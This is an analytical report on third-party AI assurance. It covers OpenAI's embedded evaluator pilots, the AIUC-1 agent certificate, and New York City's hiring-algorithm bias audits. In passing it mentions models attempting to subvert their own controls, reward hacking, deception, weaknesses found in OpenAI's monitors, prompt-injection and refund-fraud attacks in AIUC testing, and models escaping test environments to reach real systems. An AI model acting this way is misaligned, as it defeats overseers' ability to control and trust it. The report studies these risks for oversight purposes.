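OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a detailed commentary, quotes many of the terms. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring records and model checkpoints (versions saved during training). They may also talk to the researchers responsible for the work.

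Apollo has the clearest schedule. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it.

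Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitor missed part of a training run, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but it also means that Apollo can use candid conversations mostly as leads for further investigation.

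METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which will cover the monitors. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already spent three weeks attacking those monitors and found several new weaknesses.

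Transluce has the shortest stay and has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests it refuses.

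Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is serious because Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise during internal use. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions.

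Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging the company.

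### How much assurance this provides

In January 2026, before either scheme existed, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing such arrangements. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much confidence they can justify.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
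| AAL-2 | Assess risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. Its team has broad access, can hear from employees directly and assesses the company's practices as well as its models. Apollo's pilot has some features of AAL-2, since it follows models from training to internal use, but it covers only one kind of risk. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is limited to a single training run. Transluce's pilot fits AAL-1, because OpenAI chooses most of what the team will see.

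Goodfire's work hardly belongs on the scale, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers. Too little is public about Accenture and SecureBio to place them. Nobody has reached AAL-3 or AAL-4. Even an evaluator with a company laptop can't be sure that the company has no records elsewhere.

The scale measures how much the auditor can find out, and Brundage and colleagues treat clear reporting as a separate requirement. In METR's November assessment, for example, deep access gave METR stronger grounds for its conclusions, but readers saw much less than METR had because of the redactions.

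Working inside a company also does not automatically make the assurance continuous. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots are long point-in-time assessments unless OpenAI renews them. If a system changes materially once every two months on average, as assumed earlier for testing intervals, the chance of at least one change is about 50% during a six-week stay and 86% during a four-month stay. Apollo will therefore probably see the effects of a change, which a short test before release would miss, but its findings will start to become outdated once the team leaves. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

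### Few buyers and few sellers

Only a handful of companies need this service, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a large part of its possible market, and the others will know about the dispute.

There are also few sellers, and most are specialists. But Apollo, METR and Transluce are all examining whether models at OpenAI behave as intended, which gives the public three partly independent assessments of the same question. If one team misses something or softens its report, another may expose it.

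Small evaluators have little room to take on more clients. Apollo had roughly 15 to 20 full-time staff by the January estimate, so a six-person project would occupy about a third of its staff. Losing such a project would hurt even an evaluator that takes no fee. The best-known evaluators also have some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a credible outside opinion has few substitutes for METR.

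New evaluators have less of that power. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation, notes that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. This favours established evaluators, because readers have more reason to trust a report the company couldn't block, and new evaluators need such reports to build a reputation.

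Worries about trade secrets could further reduce the supply of evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes discussions about barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would be a reasonable precaution for individuals, but in a field with a few hundred full-time staff, METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, and smaller organisations might have to choose between them.

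Government institutes add testing capacity and don't charge the developer. This puts some pressure on sellers of short pre-release tests to lower their prices or offer more, but less than a free public supplier would in most markets, because the developer still decides whether the institute gets the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern inside the institute and the wider government.

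Permission to test doesn't always let outside evaluators verify a developer's safeguards. OpenAI fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of that test, even though a capable government tester had been involved.

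Safe testing is also expensive. In several cyber security evaluations in 2026, models reached real systems outside the test environment. OpenAI (2026) described this happening in tests by the UK institute and the security firm Irregular. OpenAI responded by reviewing how testers isolate models, handle passwords, monitor activity and decide when to stop. These precautions add to fixed costs, which already burden small evaluators the most.

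Evaluators also have to secure their own systems. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they obtained nothing sensitive.

Embedding shifts some of these costs to the developer, which supplies secure devices, computing power and office space. This makes it easier for a small non-profit to do the work, but the evaluator then depends on the developer for tools as well as access, even when no money changes hands.

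### Disputes over access and independence

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, has criticised how little the assessors at OpenAI can see. She said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

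These limits matter because an evaluator does not know in advance which employee has noticed a problem. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek formal confirmation of what they learn informally. But an employee with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the conversation beforehand. OpenAI's disputed dismissals of researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR give staff another reason to be cautious about informal contact.

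Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though he approves of the four assessors and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily. Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, but the November agreements give them selected materials for particular projects. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something fuller.

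OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both points support starting with a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept the original promise. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

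Control over publication is harder to settle because evaluators and companies both have a good argument. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported a month later that both companies had sought significant control in private negotiations because they feared that reports or departing evaluators might reveal trade secrets to rivals. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information they most want to protect can also be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

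METR accepts that developers may reasonably check reports for confidential information. It did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI reviewed the report on its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. The autumn agreements improve on this by letting evaluators disclose that redactions affected their findings, so readers can at least tell that something is missing. A company that removes too much will also attract suspicion.

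Evaluators and developers also have close personal and professional ties. Few people understand how to train and test frontier models, and many of them have worked at the same companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly researched training meant to prevent models from scheming, so Apollo may now have to judge methods it helped to study. Friendship and shared work can make an evaluator reluctant to publish a harsh conclusion, even without pressure from the company.

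The usual reply is that experience inside these companies makes the evaluators competent. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise matters, along with access and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times before someone moves between the evaluator and the company. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply to moves in both directions.

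Some evidence also suggests that evaluators will criticise a company they work with closely. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and explained how they differed. Readers could therefore see what METR had objected to before Anthropic responded.

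## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents with quarterly retesting

Embedded evaluators serve a handful of frontier developers. Many more companies build AI agents on those developers' models, and their customers want evidence that the agents won't leak data or give away money. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, certifies these agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. A certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes new tests at least every three months.

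AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification. Fortune (2025) reported that the investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, a large model supplier. He therefore has a stake in a company that certifies products built on models like Anthropic's.

### One applicant's path to a certificate

A company applying for AIUC-1 first chooses what to certify. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the applicant has a lot of freedom over which agent, tools and data to include. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, writes that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. But a company could also certify a simple agent and let customers assume that the certificate covers the others.

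AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and help to close them. The standard has about 50 requirements, covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. In July 2026, AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, used a refund agent as an example. The applicant would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits and that the system records each tool use. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. AIUC also lists letting users pause or stop an agent as optional, so two certified agents can have quite different protections.

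Next, AIUC attacks the agent. Its testers try to obtain unauthorised refunds, extract restricted data and make the agent invent facts. They also try prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* that many are variants of one another. For example, the same injection might appear in several languages.

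The overlap makes a clean result weaker evidence. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, that would give 95% confidence that it would fail fewer than 0.06% of similar attacks. If the 5,000 tests were variants of 50 attacks, and the agent responded the same way to every variant of an attack, the limit would be about 6%. Neither figure covers attacks unlike those in the library.

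An accredited auditor reviews the rest of the evidence. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says this includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sigman, who works for the auditor Schellman, says the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

The evidence is thinner for the worst harms. AIUC-1 includes a requirement to prevent the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the main evidence it calls for is the model developer's own test results, so the certificate adds little on these risks to what the developer has already reported.

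### Retests and failures

AIUC repeats the technical tests each quarter, and the auditor reviews the controls once a year. If systems change as often as assumed earlier, quarterly results describe the current version about half the time. AIUC-1 partly addresses this by requiring companies to test significant changes themselves and to name someone who approves them, but customers get no outside check on those changes until the next quarter.

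AIUC also updates the standard quarterly. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Frequent revision helps the tests keep pace with new attacks, but two certificates may be based on different requirements. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company that holds the certificate, advises buyers to check which version the auditor used.

It is unclear what happens when an agent fails a retest. Mindgard found no published repair procedure or grace period. The standard requires companies to record test results, fix problems and track how long the fixes take, but the requirements that AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board set no pass mark or repair deadline. They also don't require anyone to tell customers about a failed retest, so a customer who checked the certificate before the failure might never hear about it.

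Some privacy is reasonable, because announcing a weakness before the company has fixed it would help attackers. AIUC could still publish how many agents failed each quarter and how many lost their certificates. Until it does, buyers should ask for the latest retest results, as Zeltser advises.

### Auditors and the owner of the standard

Schellman was the first firm AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI also sells the audit of operational controls. AIUC keeps most of the other work.

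| Task | Who does it | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with outside advisers | Easier rules attract applicants, and some advisers sell agents |
| Accredit auditors | AIUC | Auditors need AIUC's approval to do this work |
| Help applicants close gaps | AIUC and the auditor | Both later assess work they advised on |
| Review controls | An auditor the applicant chooses | The auditor wants repeat business |
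| Attack the agent | AIUC | A failure may cost AIUC a customer |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC | A refusal may cost AIUC a customer |
| Arrange insurance | AIUC, with established insurers | AIUC earns more when it sells more policies |

Outside auditors add some independence. They have their own reputations to protect, and they may notice missing records that AIUC's attacks would not reveal. Having AIUC run all the attacks also helps, because an applicant can't get easier ones by shopping around for a lenient auditor.

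The arrangement still gives AIUC a great deal of power, because auditors answer to AIUC and it also decides whether to issue the certificate. Zeltser contrasts this with ISO/IEC 42001, whose certifiers answer to separate accreditation bodies. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

It also creates a single point of failure. Several firms compete to audit, but one firm does all the technical testing within the scheme (an HHI of 10,000). If AIUC's library misses a kind of attack, every certified agent may share the weakness. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", and that warning applies to its own tests too. AIUC could reduce the risk by letting a second firm run some of the attacks and asking an outside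 body to accredit the auditors.

### Whether insurance keeps the tests honest

AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, respond to the charge of conflicted interests in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. They present standards, audits and insurance as parts of one system. A company that certifies a dangerous agent and then insures it will lose money when the agent fails, so AIUC should want accurate tests. A credit rating agency, by contrast, doesn't repay investors when a highly rated bond defaults.

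This is a good argument for an insurer that pays claims from its own funds, but AIUC may not be one. Mindgard, relying on unnamed media reports, describes AIUC as an agent that designs and prices policies while licensed insurers such as Beazley pay the claims. AIUC would earn a commission on each policy, perhaps with a bonus if claims are low.

Suppose that AIUC takes a 20% commission on premiums, plus 10% of the insurer's profit across all its policies, and that a certified agent brings in a premium of $100,000 and causes $120,000 in claims. AIUC earns $20,000 in commission and loses $4,000 of its profit share, so it is $16,000 better off, while the insurer loses $36,000. The insurer would withdraw after enough bad policies, which gives AIUC a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than if it paid the claims itself.

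The licensed insurer may therefore be the best check on AIUC, because it has its own money at risk and no reason to protect the certificate's reputation. It could demand AIUC's raw test results or hire another tester before agreeing to a policy. More generally, insurers could curb assessor shopping if they chose the assessor and made cover conditional on the result.

An insurer can also protect itself without better tests, by charging more, capping its payments or excluding the risks it understands least. It cares only about losses that lead to claims, and it pays nothing if an agent gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice and nobody notices.

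The first insurance policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and covers the voice agents that its customers use. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, lists data leakage and financial loss caused by hallucinations (false statements by the AI) among the risks covered. The price, payment limit, exclusions and claims figures do not appear to be public. The policy dates from around February 2026, so even complete claims data would cover less than a year, and the argument for insurance still rests on incentives rather than results.

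### How far it has spread

Adoption has been quick, though most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the certificate, hold it or audit against it. KPMG, one of the four largest accountancy firms, has certified one of its own agents. KPMG lists Fin, the legal AI company Harvey and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI for auditors, announced its certificate in May. BlackLine, a maker of financial software, followed in November, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

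KPMG is also joining the consortium of security executives that advises on the standard, and Dattani said KPMG's certification could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". If that relationship included auditing, KPMG would assess other companies against a standard that it had helped shape and that AIUC had applied to KPMG's own product.

The consortium had more than 60 members when Schellman became an auditor and now has more than 250. KPMG describes them as security leaders at Fortune 1000 companies, and Sensiba describes them as leaders at Fortune 500 companies. The consortium's size is poor evidence of demand for the certificate, because an executive can advise AIUC without requiring suppliers to hold it. Companies that sell agents have also contributed, including UiPath, which became a founding technical contributor in November 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *UiPath Becomes Founding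 Contributor to AIUC-1 Security Standard* (2025).

AIUC's most important partnership so far is with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants. In October 2026, the two organizations launched a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a security report that the AICPA governs and many software buyers already request, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

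The AICPA has an interest in creating work for its members. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants are well placed to evaluate AI because they are used to working independently and under strict licensing. Licensing could be an improvement, because a regulator can discipline a careless accountant even when AIUC is satisfied with the work. However, licensing would not provide an independent check of AIUC's technical tests.

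No public study appears to show that certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones. A simple comparison wouldn't show whether certification reduces failures, because companies that seek a certificate were probably more careful to begin with. A better study would follow the same agents before and after certification, alongside similar agents whose makers had applied but were still waiting. AIUC tests every applicant, so it has much of the data for the before-and-after comparison. Published failure rates for first and later tests would at least show whether agents improve.

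### How a certificate becomes the default

A certificate can become dominant without that evidence. A bank with hundreds of software suppliers would rather ask all of them for one familiar document than learn to judge several. Suppliers then buy the certificate that most customers request, and auditors train staff to meet the demand. This makes the certificate easier to obtain, so more buyers feel able to insist on it.

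A rival has to overcome that advantage even if its tests are better. Suppose any certificate costs a supplier $50,000 a year and is worth $5,000 for each customer who asks for it. If 40 customers ask for the established certificate, it is worth $200,000, while a new one that five ask for is worth only $25,000, less than it costs. The supplier won't buy the new one until more customers ask for it, and customers have little reason to ask for a certificate that few suppliers hold.

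AIUC has worked on both the demand and supply sides of this market. The security executives in its consortium can influence what their companies request from suppliers, and the AICPA can bring in accountants. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has added AIUC-1 to its STAR Registry, a public directory of security assessments. Sensiba says the alliance also helped develop the standard, so the listing is not an independent endorsement.

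The closest competitors differ in what they examine. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a whole organisation manages AI, and many auditors recommend holding it together with AIUC-1. HITRUST, best known for security certification in American health care, has requirements for AI systems, including that companies consider at least twice a year whether their training data needs more protection from attack. Companies do this review themselves, whereas AIUC-1 requires outsiders to attack the finished agent every quarter. Mindgard knows of no other published standard for agents that combines certification with such attacks.

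Mindgard expects the strongest challenge to AIUC-1 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already publishes guidance on managing AI risk. Federal agencies and many companies follow NIST's advice, so a NIST standard for agents would start with buyers that a new private certificate lacks. ISO or the security group OWASP could also develop a standard.

Switching to another certificate might not be very hard. Sensiba already audits against AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and HITRUST, and a supplier could reuse many of the same records for each. AIUC publishes its requirements, so a competitor could write compatible ones, but it would still need its own attack library and a name buyers trust. Only AIUC can issue an official AIUC-1 certificate, and arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in an independent catalogue of software quality standards, cautions that a single small company runs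 the scheme. If AIUC closed or a large AI developer bought it, the published requirements would remain available, but certificate holders would need someone else to run the quarterly tests.

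## New York City's required audits of hiring algorithms

Companies buy AIUC-1 certificates because their customers ask for them, but New York City's Local Law 144 makes an audit compulsory. Since July 2023, it has required employers to get an annual bias audit for certain software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it is an early test of whether a legal duty can create a working audit market. The resulting market was tiny. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found only 44 audit reports published in the law's first 16 months.

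### What employers must do

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

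Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool if its score, ranking or recommendation is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another that uses the same software differently does not.

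The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a job with the employer or vendor or a financial interest in either. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody accredits auditors for this work. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### The impact ratio

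The audit's main calculation is simple. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick and colleagues give an example with two groups:

| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
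|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but employers know that a lower ratio could lead to a lawsuit.

The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

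If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss bias among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

Combining results from several jobs can also hide bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool advances 50 men and 30 women for the first, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.60 for each job, but 1.00 when the jobs are combined. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race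 and role.

Missing data makes the results even less certain. If the tool in the table had also assessed 20 people of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. When they assumed that all of these applicants belonged to a single group, and repeated this for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% could have been.

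### Why a missing audit proved nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audits and notices on employers' websites, as if they were applying for jobs. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, so low-wage employers may behave differently.

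The study could not determine how many of the 95% of employers for which it found no posted audit were breaking the law. One of these employers might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool had too little influence on decisions to be covered by the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report on an obscure page, or have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

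Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using the tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Like assessor shopping, withholding audits means that readers see only the favourable reports.

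Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits contained in their 44 reports. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it appears to, because a full audit has 23 ratios and a small share of low ones can be spread across many audits. The later sample was also larger and included reports from software vendors.

### Who sold the audits

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts during the law's first months for *Auditing Work* (2024). The audit sellers included law firms and specialists in statistics, software and occupational psychology. Management consultancies that sold AI audits for other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, did not sell them for this one.

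Many sellers of audits also prepared clients for an audit, advised them on fixing the problems it found, or certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Two interviewees said advice paid better than the audit itself, which a client needs only once a year. Auditors disagreed about whether they could sell both audits and advice and remain independent. Some employers treated another department of their own company as the independent auditor, which appears to break the city's rule against auditors who work for the employer.

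Getting the data was often harder than doing the calculation. The employer has to obtain the audit, but the software vendor usually holds the data, and the law does not require the vendor to share it. One auditor said the vendor was the only adversary in the process. Vendors worried about trade secrets, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes blocked access.

Employers' records could be poor too. One client had no data on applicants' sex, so it assumed that half were men because about half the US population is male. The rules prohibit guessing applicants' sex or race, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that this still happened. Another auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily select data that gave excellent results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence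 to collect and how to interpret it.

An employer without enough real data may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of reports, including cases where the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit does not measure how the tool treats real people.

The 44 reports came from 11 identified auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. If the other eight had equal shares, the HHI would be about 1,300, close to that of a market with eight equal firms. The low volume of work was therefore a bigger problem than concentration. Auditors published an average of only about four reports each in 16 months, which is very little work to build a business on. Unpublished audits would add to that, but nobody knows how many there were.

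A single audit can also serve several employers. The rules let employers that use the same tool pool their data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on other companies' data alone. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some results. Sharing an audit saves money, but a reader can't tell from the report how one employer's use of the tool affects applicants.

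There appear to be no public figures on audit prices, but the work is easy to standardise. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate the required tests. When every auditor must produce the same ratios and buyers gain little from a more thorough report, a careful firm will struggle to charge more than a careless one.

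### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

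The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department took the companies' names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked only employers that had published something.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, describes the city's response. DCI sells the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than handle complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why so few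 people complained, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more under the existing law. Wright and colleagues wrote that it had no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that it had this power but rarely used it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare.

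Enforcement may now become stricter. In 2026 the department gained more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. It is unclear whether the city had fined anyone under Local Law 144 by that month. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

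### Why demand stayed low

An employer that skipped the audit had little to fear from the city. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. Assuming, for illustration, a 1% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $5,475. An employer that cared only about money would pay no more than that for an audit. It might pay even less, because publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue it for discrimination, which could cost far more than the fine.

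Job seekers, the intended readers of the audits, had little influence either. A bank can refuse to buy from a supplier without an AIUC-1 certificate, but job seekers rarely have that kind of bargaining power, and few would ever see an audit. The Cornell students often failed to find one after clicking through nearly 20 pages, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide what to do.

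### Faults of this law or of mandates

A fair objection is that New York wrote a weak law and barely enforced it, so its failure is poor evidence about audit mandates in general. One auditor compared the law to the first pancake, which is always bad but makes the later ones better. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which helped run the interview study, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing ecosystem, but it presented its findings as lessons for future audit laws.

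Many of the faults could plausibly be fixed. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and would collect all the reports in one public place. Groves and colleagues suggest placing duties on vendors and setting professional standards for auditors. A law can also prohibit the harm directly. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026).

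Some of the law's weaknesses would be hard for other jurisdictions to avoid. Vendors and large employers lobbied for the narrow definition that let so many companies opt out, and they would probably lobby for a similar one in other laws. Other regulators are short of money too. A pass mark would give audits more force, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to an employer with a biased tool. A legislature that adds one should therefore require auditors to tell the regulator about every audit they begin, so that employers can't quietly discard bad results.

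Enforcement under the city's new commissioner could show which fault mattered most. If the department starts fining employers and many more audits appear, weak enforcement was the main problem. If most employers reply that their tools fall outside the law, the main problem was how the law defines the tools it covers.

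## SOC 2 security reports and automated compliance

Business customers often require a software company to have a SOC 2 report, although no law does. In the report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how the company protects its customers' data. A bank choosing a payroll service, for example, may ask for one before signing a contract. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that some organisations use these reports to decide whether to start or continue working with a supplier.

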